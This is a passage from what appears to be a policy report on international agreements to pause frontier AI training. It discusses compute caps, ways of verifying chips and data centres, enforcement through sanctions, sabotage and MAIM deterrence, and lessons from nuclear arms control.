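Limits on capability do not weaken as training methods become more efficient, because they forbid the system itself, however it is trained. *A Narrow Path* and Wagman's pact both use such limits. However, inspectors can test a model's abilities only after training has begun. An agreement could use both a compute cap, to prevent obvious breaches, and a capability limit, to catch models that turn out more capable than expected.

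### What each country would gain

The country that is behind may suspect that a pause will keep it there. Suppose country A is eight months ahead of country B. If both stop on the same day, A keeps its lead for as long as the pause lasts. If each stops when its own models reach an agreed level, B catches up eight months after A stops. A will prefer the first rule and B the second, so a treaty that sets only a starting date favors A.

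In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to make a mutual deal more attractive. *Before parity* is more pessimistic, arguing from the history of nuclear weapons that serious talks on control must wait until China has comparable capabilities.

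If that is right, waiting for parity would be dangerous, because both countries would be building stronger models in the meantime. A common capability limit could avoid the wait, since the deal itself would give China parity. The United States would have to give up its lead. MIRI lists this among the drawbacks of its draft, but thinks it worth accepting to avoid a race to superintelligence.

Countries without a frontier developer give up less and mostly want access to what already exists. MIRI's proposal would give them security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while MAGIC would give them a share of what the project produced. Yearly benefits would encourage compliance better than a single payment, which a country could take before leaving the agreement. A country that relied on next year's chips would lose them if it broke the rules.

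## How compliance could be checked

Most of the agreements described so far would fail if members could not tell whether the others were complying. Checking this is called verification. Wagman accepts that it can't be perfect. The earlier worked example showed that how good it must be depends on the penalty for cheating and how much the members trust each other.

### What inspectors would have to show

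Suppose each government declares its large data centres and what they are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the remaining problem into four parts. Inspectors must show that:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large data centre that is missing from the declarations.

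An agreement that restricts research, as MIRI's draft does, adds a fifth part, because inspectors must also show that nobody is doing forbidden research.

A government that wants to cheat will do it wherever inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would detect 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% in hidden ones, their chance of catching a deliberate cheat is about 30%, and better monitoring of the declared sites would not raise it.

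The evidence also has to convince a rival government that expects deception. MIRI proposes that the United States and China check each other directly. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, instead recommends a new international inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons. It warns that the inspection rules would need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

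Inspectors can miss a violation, but they can also accuse a country that is complying. Suppose that one site in 1,000 is breaking the rules, and that a test detects 90% of violations but wrongly flags 2% of innocent sites. For every 1,000 sites tested, it would flag about 20 innocent ones, so a flagged site would have only about a 4% chance of being guilty. An alarm should therefore lead to questions and a closer inspection before anyone imposes a penalty.

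### Finding the chips

Records of chip production and sales are the best place to start. Inspectors would combine factory output, sales and shipping documents into a register of who owns each chip and where it is. The register could be nearly complete for new chips, because so few factories make them.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the records may not show which building the chips are in.

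Satellite images can help find data centres, and taking them requires no permission from the country being photographed. A building with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. At 1,000 chips, the equipment looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their estimate of what satellites can find depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

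Electricity records are another source of evidence, if the utility company cooperates. AI data centres draw a large and nearly constant amount of power, but so do aluminium smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors can therefore use the records to list places to visit, but not to tell what the electricity is for.

A site with 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts if each chip used about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling. That is more than 100,000 American homes use on average. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult to conceal, though they don't completely rule it out. The table covers smaller sites, using the same power figure and the earlier chip section's assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

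| Chips | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | A very large cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Ordinary commercial cooling equipment | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | Almost nothing | 9.5 months | 79 years |

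Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on the limit the agreement sets. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need eight years to reach the 10²⁶ threshold in Hawley's bill, but only a month to reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. Inspectors enforcing the lower cap must therefore find much smaller sites.

### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors with access to a data centre can count its chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to confirm that none leave. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an early (November 2024) survey of the options, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that governments could begin such inspections immediately. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites.

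Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. The crudest remedy is to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one point. A shutdown is also fairly easy to confirm, since idle chips use little electricity and give off little heat. But everyone who relied on the data centre would lose its services, including people using AI that the agreement permits.

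Inspectors would also need to visit suspicious, undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A similar right in an AI agreement would add little if governments were just as reluctant to accuse each other.

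### Checking what chips do without revealing secrets

To keep permitted services running, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. The simplest way would be to show them all the code, data and model weights. Companies and armed forces would refuse, because a rival could steal what its inspectors saw. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, therefore look for ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets. One scheme works roughly like this:

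1. Devices on the data centre's network cables compute a short code, known as a hash, for the data passing through. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but even a small change to the data would produce a different hash.
2. Inspectors later choose some of these records to check, and the operator sends the original data to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the hashes, and repeat the calculation to see whether it was the declared one.
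4. The inspectors learn only whether the work complied.

Inspectors don't have to repeat all the recorded work. If 1% of it belongs to a forbidden training run, inspectors who check 300 pieces at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one piece of that run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting such devices on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from MIRI, describes a similar system that owners could quickly add to existing data centres. Neither would help with a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. The neutral data centre would also be hard to set up, since each government would have to trust equipment that the other had helped to build. *US-China Verification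 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how the two countries could pursue research on tools that both trust.

**Electrical sensors** reveal less about the work, so they threaten secrecy less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded the current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours. A monitoring program learned the patterns of permitted work (an idle chip or one running a finished model) and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

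These results are impressive for a first test, but at the same rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised alarms together, as they probably would during a large training run. The method also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss forbidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

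**Security features inside chips** could provide the most detailed evidence. Some chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state.

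**Cryptographic proofs** may eventually reduce the need to trust hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. This could help show that a company was running an approved model. It would not account for chips that produced no proofs, so inspectors would still have to check that the declared work accounted for all the chips' computing capacity.

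**Slower connections between chips**, the safeguard against forbidden training described earlier, have had some practical tests, with encouraging results in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. The company Amodo has built a prototype. Inspectors would mainly have to confirm that the limits stayed in place, and would not need to read any code.

Some researchers want to concentrate on proving that chips are running only approved models. That would be enough to verify a complete pause in training. Checking that a training run stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would let some training continue. The *AI 2040* plan recommends starting with the first kind of check and adding checks on training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that the first kind is useful but warns against relying on it alone. MIRI's draft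 would need both, because it permits small training runs.

### Checking a ban on research

Research is much harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

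Scher nevertheless lists 28 measures that could help. Companies with the relevant expertise would have to declare themselves. AI systems could then review these companies' code for forbidden experiments and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had deceived or tampered with the reviewing AI.

Inspectors could also check training runs on large declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. Someone could still invent a better method in secret, but would find it hard to use it on the world's largest computers. Scher considers this one of the most valuable measures. Small experiments could escape inspection, but that matters much less as long as a dangerous model still needs a large cluster.

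A ban would also discourage people who might never get caught. Scher guesses that making such research a crime would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate could be far too optimistic for a state that ran a secret project and protected its researchers from prosecution.

Monitoring will get harder once AI can do most of the research, because copies of a model are easier to hide than a team of scientists. But monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher warns that governments could misuse many of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

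### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who work on a secret project may reveal it. Governments could set up anonymous channels for reports, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and offer them rewards, or asylum for their families. Scher uses as a model an American programme for reporting financial crimes, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

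Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 99%. If only 20 know, it is 18%. Whistleblowers are therefore a much stronger safeguard against large projects than against small, carefully chosen teams. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that whistleblowers would be likely, because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people already feared AI. This argument is weaker for a country that punishes whistleblowers' relatives than for one where people can safely speak out.

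Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials and look for contradictions between their accounts. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, though this could discourage honesty. Polygraph tests are unlikely to solve the problem. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. A suspicious result might still justify further investigation.

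Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, trace payments and recruit informants without the other country's permission. They can look for hidden data centres, forbidden research and false declarations. But they usually want to protect their sources, so other governments may have to take their word for what they have found. The agencies also make mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended largely on one informant, who had invented the story.

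### Combining imperfect methods

Several weak detection methods can be strong together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have a 40% chance of detecting a hidden project. If the methods are independent, all three will miss it 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the combined chance of detection is 78%.

In practice, a government that hides its buildings well probably also chooses its staff carefully and protects its communications. Suppose half of all cheating governments are careless and half are careful. Each method still detects 40% of them on average, but the share detected by at least one method falls to 62%.

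| | Careless cheat | Careful cheat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one method detects it | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that at least one of three does | 97% | 27% | 62% |

The average is also too high for the case that matters most. A superpower secretly building superintelligence would presumably be careful, and the inspectors' chance of catching it would be 27%. Adding a fourth method with the same weakness would raise this only to 34%. A method that worked as well against careful cheats as against careless ones would help much more.

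False alarms accumulate too. If each of the three methods has a 5% chance a year of raising a false alarm about a country, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% a year. Inspectors could act only when two methods agreed, but they would then miss more violations. They would also have to make sure that the two reports came from different sources, because a single informant can make several agencies appear to agree.

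Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology (features inside chips, devices on network cables, and sensors), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). Building several layers makes sense even if one seems sufficient, because an attack that defeated the chips' security would not necessarily silence a whistleblower. However, the layers are designed to find projects that use thousands of chips for months, not small-scale research.

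### How soon a deal could be checked

The answer depends on which method an agreement needs, and most of the technical ones are unfinished.

| Method | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Immediately, if governments allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | With relatively little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| Devices added outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues). Under two years to design and test one version, before installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
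| New safeguards inside chips | Several years before enough chips have them (Harack and colleagues) |
| Reliable checks on rules for data-centre computing | Not possible in 2025, but possible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The case that governments could check a deal within a year or two is fairly strong if the deal is a simple halt to large training runs. Inspectors could count the known chips, and governments could shut down any data centre whose work they couldn't verify. The blogger David (in Somerville) reaches much the same conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), writing that a pause today would probably mean closing data centres, and that better tools would let them reopen.

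A deal that kept those data centres running would take longer. Harack and colleagues expect a few years of intense work to be enough, even if developers learn to train models across many sites and algorithms improve quickly. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but think states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress. Most of these estimates date from 2024 and 2025. Work since then has produced better prototypes and experiments, but no government has tested a complete system against a rival trying to defeat it.

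Sceptics object that software research and small sites will escape any inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten find that governments can probably track new chips and supervise known ones, but that searches for hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips are much less reliable. Scher's evidence suggests that research is even harder to monitor. It is therefore very doubtful that inspectors could enforce a permanent ban on all research towards superintelligence.

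Experiments on a few chips threaten a short halt less than a long one. Many ideas that work on eight chips fail at a larger scale, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing the bigger experiments needed to test them. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, a training run that would take eight years today at a hidden 1,000-chip site would take about five weeks after four years of progress. Governments would have to improve their inspections at least as quickly, or slow the research that makes small sites more dangerous.

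## What to do about states that refuse or cheat

Detecting violations deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Unlike a member that cheats, a state that refuses to join an agreement (a holdout) has broken no promise. Other governments can put pressure on both, but few could do much to the United States or China. Each has a veto in the United Nations Security Council and can block the council from authorising sanctions or force against it.

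The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Who could apply it | Cost to the enforcer | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from chips, cloud services and markets | The United States and the few countries that make chips or chipmaking equipment | Lost sales, and a former customer that learns to make its own chips | Strong over months or years against a state that imports its chips |
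| Sanctions on banks, trade and assets | The United States, the EU and China | Lost trade and retaliation | Some influence on smaller economies, little on a superpower |
| Withdrawal of shared benefits | The members that provide them | Small | Discourages cheating by members that depend on the benefits, but does not affect holdouts |
| Covert disruption | States with strong intelligence agencies | Little money, but a risk of exposure and retaliation | A delay, probably of months |
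| Military force | Mainly the United States and China | Lives, diplomatic isolation and possibly a wider war | Years of delay for a small state, but a possible nuclear war with a large one |

### Exclusion, sanctions and lost benefits

Cloud services are the quickest to withdraw, because the provider controls the computers. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company cut off all access the same evening. A ban on chip sales works more slowly, because a state that refuses to join keeps the chips it already has. With 10,000 H100s, it could exceed MIRI's training cap in about three days. Exclusion therefore works best if it begins before a state has built up a stock of chips.

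The enforcer also has to keep its restrictions in place. In 2025 the United States required a licence for sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China and later reversed the decision, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out. Companies that lose sales will lobby to end any ban, and a holdout that expects them to succeed may wait for the ban to end.

Sanctions would extend the pressure to the rest of the economy. They would probably have little effect on a government that believed superintelligence would make it dominant, because it could accept a few bad years in order to win. They might have more effect on the banks and suppliers that the project relied on. Sanctions on China would also be expensive, because China could retaliate. During a trade dispute in April 2025, it restricted exports of several rare-earth metals, and some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines.

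Withdrawing benefits, such as access to supervised computing power, is cheap and easy to justify. But members must first have created benefits worth losing.

If a cheating state would lose 0.3 from these three penalties together, and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the expected penalty would be 0.15. In the earlier moderate-risk example, that would cut the confidence each side needs in the other from 75% to 38%. The same penalty would not be enough in the low-risk example, where a state gains by racing unless it expects to lose at least 0.25. Economic penalties can sustain an agreement that its members mostly want, but they are unlikely to restrain a state that thinks the race is worth winning.

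### Sabotage and military force

Governments have often sabotaged weapons programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The results have been limited. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). AI developers can also restore a saved copy of a model and repeat the lost work. Sabotage therefore mainly gives diplomats more time.

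If a government sabotages a project without admitting it, the victim can more easily choose not to retaliate. However, secrecy makes the penalty less useful as a warning, because other states may never learn of it. Sabotage could also damage inspections, because a list of declared data centres could be used to pick targets. Members would be reluctant to declare their sites unless the others had promised not to sabotage compliant ones.

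Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft agreement keeps this option only for narrow operations against facilities developing superintelligence, and only after other methods have failed. International law is still an obstacle, because the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined it. Many governments would deny that training a model amounts to an attack that justifies self-defence.

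One strike might be enough to stop a small state, because data centres take years to build and a coalition that controlled the chip supply could refuse to replace the chips it had destroyed. Striking a superpower would be harder. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

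### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals might sabotage each other even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

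1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could overpower its rivals, and a state that lost control of one could destroy everybody.
2. Rivals would therefore treat any attempt to build one as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt the attempt, because AI data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most developers have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile.
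4. A state that expected this response would be less likely to try.

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten sabotage, and recommend ways to make the threats less dangerous. Each side would need to see what the other was building and know what would provoke an attack. The main red line would be fully autonomous AI research. A state that saw its rival approach the line would begin with mild disruption and escalate gradually, giving the rival time to back down. Neither side would fortify its projects so heavily that only extreme measures could stop them.

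The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has finished, so the threat does not depend on surviving an attack or knowing who carried it out. Mazarr objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM should not be judged by the standards of retaliation. But the difference matters in a crisis, because a leader who must act before a rival finishes cannot wait for better information the way a leader who can retaliate later can.

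The red line is a weak point. MIRI argues that a state could approach autonomous research in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use the threat to obtain those inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to act. These points explain why a rival might be cautious, but not how the other side would know when to strike. A government relying on spies would struggle to distinguish a company whose AI does 90% of the research from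 one whose AI does all of it.

It is also unclear how much the threat of sabotage would deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts or a rival destroys it. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of surviving sabotage. Continuing then offers a 20% chance of dominance and halting offers none, so the state has little reason to halt unless its rivals threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Such a threat would bring them closer to war. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises about an AI race, players often had the United States and China sabotage each other, which slowed both countries without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja say that slowing a rival is useful in itself, because the rival has to spend money on defence and its reaction to mild attacks shows how determined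 it is.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is also sceptical. He and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one.

Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts the chance that MAIM delays American AI by at least six months at about 25%. This estimate multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The result is very sensitive to these guesses. It would be 51% if each were 80%, and about 13% if each were 50%.

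MIRI would keep deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip factories or the large data centres that frontier training needs. Like a compute cap, an earlier threshold would let other states catch a cheater when it was further from superintelligence.

### Middle powers

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which host no frontier developer but have some influence through their markets or industries. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) considers what such countries would do if AI advanced quickly and nobody coordinated to stop it. In its model, the superpowers race until one of them dominates the world, people lose control of AI, or a country that is falling behind attacks the one in the lead and starts a major war. Middle powers are too weak to compete and cannot on their own make a superpower stop.

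Middle powers could instead back one superpower and hope it wins, which Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". The patron would have to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. If the chances of these were, for illustration, 50%, 80% and 90%, the wager would succeed 36% of the time. Even then, a middle power would have no recourse if its patron ignored its sovereignty. Amadori and colleagues assume that AI capability overwhelmingly determines which countries have power. They find the outcome much harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate research.

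*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes instead a bloc whose members would refuse to export AI hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of non-members' AI services. These restrictions are meant to press other countries to join, even if the bloc has few members at first. Members would also accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft.

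Such a bloc would have real power if it included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies dominate key stages of the chip supply chain. It could leave American developers short of new chips within months, though they could keep training on the ones they had. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military support, and the Dutch company ASML depends on American suppliers. Washington could press each member separately or offer it a better deal to leave. A bloc without these countries could refuse to buy AI services, but could do little to stop anyone from training a model.

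By contrast, Forethought suggests that middle powers help the United States against China and bargain for a share of the gains while the United States still needs them. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), Leicht thinks that middle powers' attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic regulation were always marginal and are now counterproductive.

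A bloc looks more promising as support for an agreement between the superpowers than as a replacement for one. Once the United States and China had both accepted limits, they would have less reason to punish chipmaking countries for refusing to supply a country that cheated. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that a serious enough threat can unite even enemies, citing the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. But Japan was already an obvious enemy, whereas governments would have to unite against superintelligence before it had harmed anyone.

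### Whether enforcement could start a war

The hardest objection to enforcing a stop is that it could lead to war between nuclear powers. If American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese factory hid a forbidden data centre, and the United States attacked it, China would see the attack as unprovoked and might retaliate. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are true.

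Supporters of enforcement reply that an unregulated race carries the same danger. A country that is falling behind may attack before its rival becomes unbeatable. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. The leader may also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war unlikely overall, but more likely to be launched to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A halt that held would remove the leader's temptation, because no country would have a monopoly to protect.

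James Fearon, in the same collection as Mueller, gives a reason to think both dangers are smaller. He doubts that AGI would let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. If he is right, a nuclear power with well-protected weapons would remain very hard to conquer and would have less reason to start a war over a rival's lead. This reassurance applies to domination by another state, not to an AI that no state controls.

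The reply shows that giving up enforcement would not remove the danger of war, but it doesn't show that the danger would be the same with or without enforcement. The total risk depends on how long a race or a stop lasts as well as on the risk each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race lasts three years with a 1% chance of war each year, while a stop lasts twenty years with a 0.2% chance each year. The stop is much safer in any given year, but its total risk of war is about 4%, compared with 3% for the race. The race would also carry the risk of losing control of AI.

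Some researchers would rather give up the threats. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect their infrastructure so that an attack would gain little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience and does not try to restrict AI progress. This approach would probably reduce the danger of war, but it would leave developers free to build superintelligence. Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, which is a less safe assumption now that AI is speeding up AI research.

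Against a superpower, the most credible penalty is for the other side to resume its own training, as in Plan A. This requires no attack and no Security Council help. But it works only if inspectors find the violation while the cheater's lead is still small, and it restarts the race the agreement was meant to end. Force is more credible against a small state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, provided the United States and China agree on its use.

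## What earlier bans and moratoria show

Governments and scientists have restrained other dangerous technologies, a few of them for decades. Agreements between military rivals are the closest parallel to a halt in AI. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call such agreements "exceedingly rare". They attribute this to the need for inspections that reveal enough to show a state is complying, but not so much that they threaten its security.

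### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. A State Department committee had proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and do all dangerous atomic work itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee's plan relied on transparency rather than immediate punishment.

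Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it tougher. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to disclose its atomic resources at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs for most of the process. The United States could therefore have learned Soviet secrets and backed out.

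The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and let each country punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspections. Many American officials supported international control only if it required no real compromise, and saw no hurry. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but an American war plan assumed the country's nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

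*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This lesson applies well to AI. If the United States demanded to count China's chips before opening its own data centres to inspection, China would have much the same reason to refuse that Stalin had.

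Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a monopoly, which counts against a joint AGI project such as MAGIC. But this is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed the outcome.

The episode also offers some hope, because within a year of Hiroshima an idea that would normally have seemed naive had become official American policy. But AI has caused no comparable disaster, and smaller scares may not be enough to change policy that much. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms of nuclear attack made governments much more open to arms control.

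### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than President Kennedy feared in March 1963. He thought the number could rise from four to ten by 1970 and to 15 or 20 by 1975, and possibly reach 25 during the 1970s, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012).

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for help with nuclear power.

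Many experts credit the treaty with the low number, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *50 Years Later* (2018). But Kennedy's figure of 25 was a warning, so the gap between it and nine is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. Some countries also had other reasons to stop seeking nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil because the Cold War had ended.

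Several states cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or never joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty has survived, but its members often disagree. Their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Six months later, Khotcholava found them still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (2026, *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

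An AI treaty modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could keep other countries from joining the race, but it would not stop the leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union built thousands more warheads after signing the 1968 treaty.

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. People smuggle chips, and anyone can copy a trained model. They add that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but consider it unproven.

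Their argument is stronger against controlling all AI than against capping the largest training runs, which still need huge numbers of chips. The harder problem is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, while a bomb needs roughly as much enriched uranium as it did decades ago.

### Limits on American and Soviet missiles

In 1968 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 858, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The Soviet Union was building quickly to catch up. The first limits came in 1972, when the two countries were roughly equal. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles.

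*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) argues that such treaties work only between equals, or when the weaker side accepts a disadvantage because it cannot win. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an example of the second case, since it allowed Japan a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

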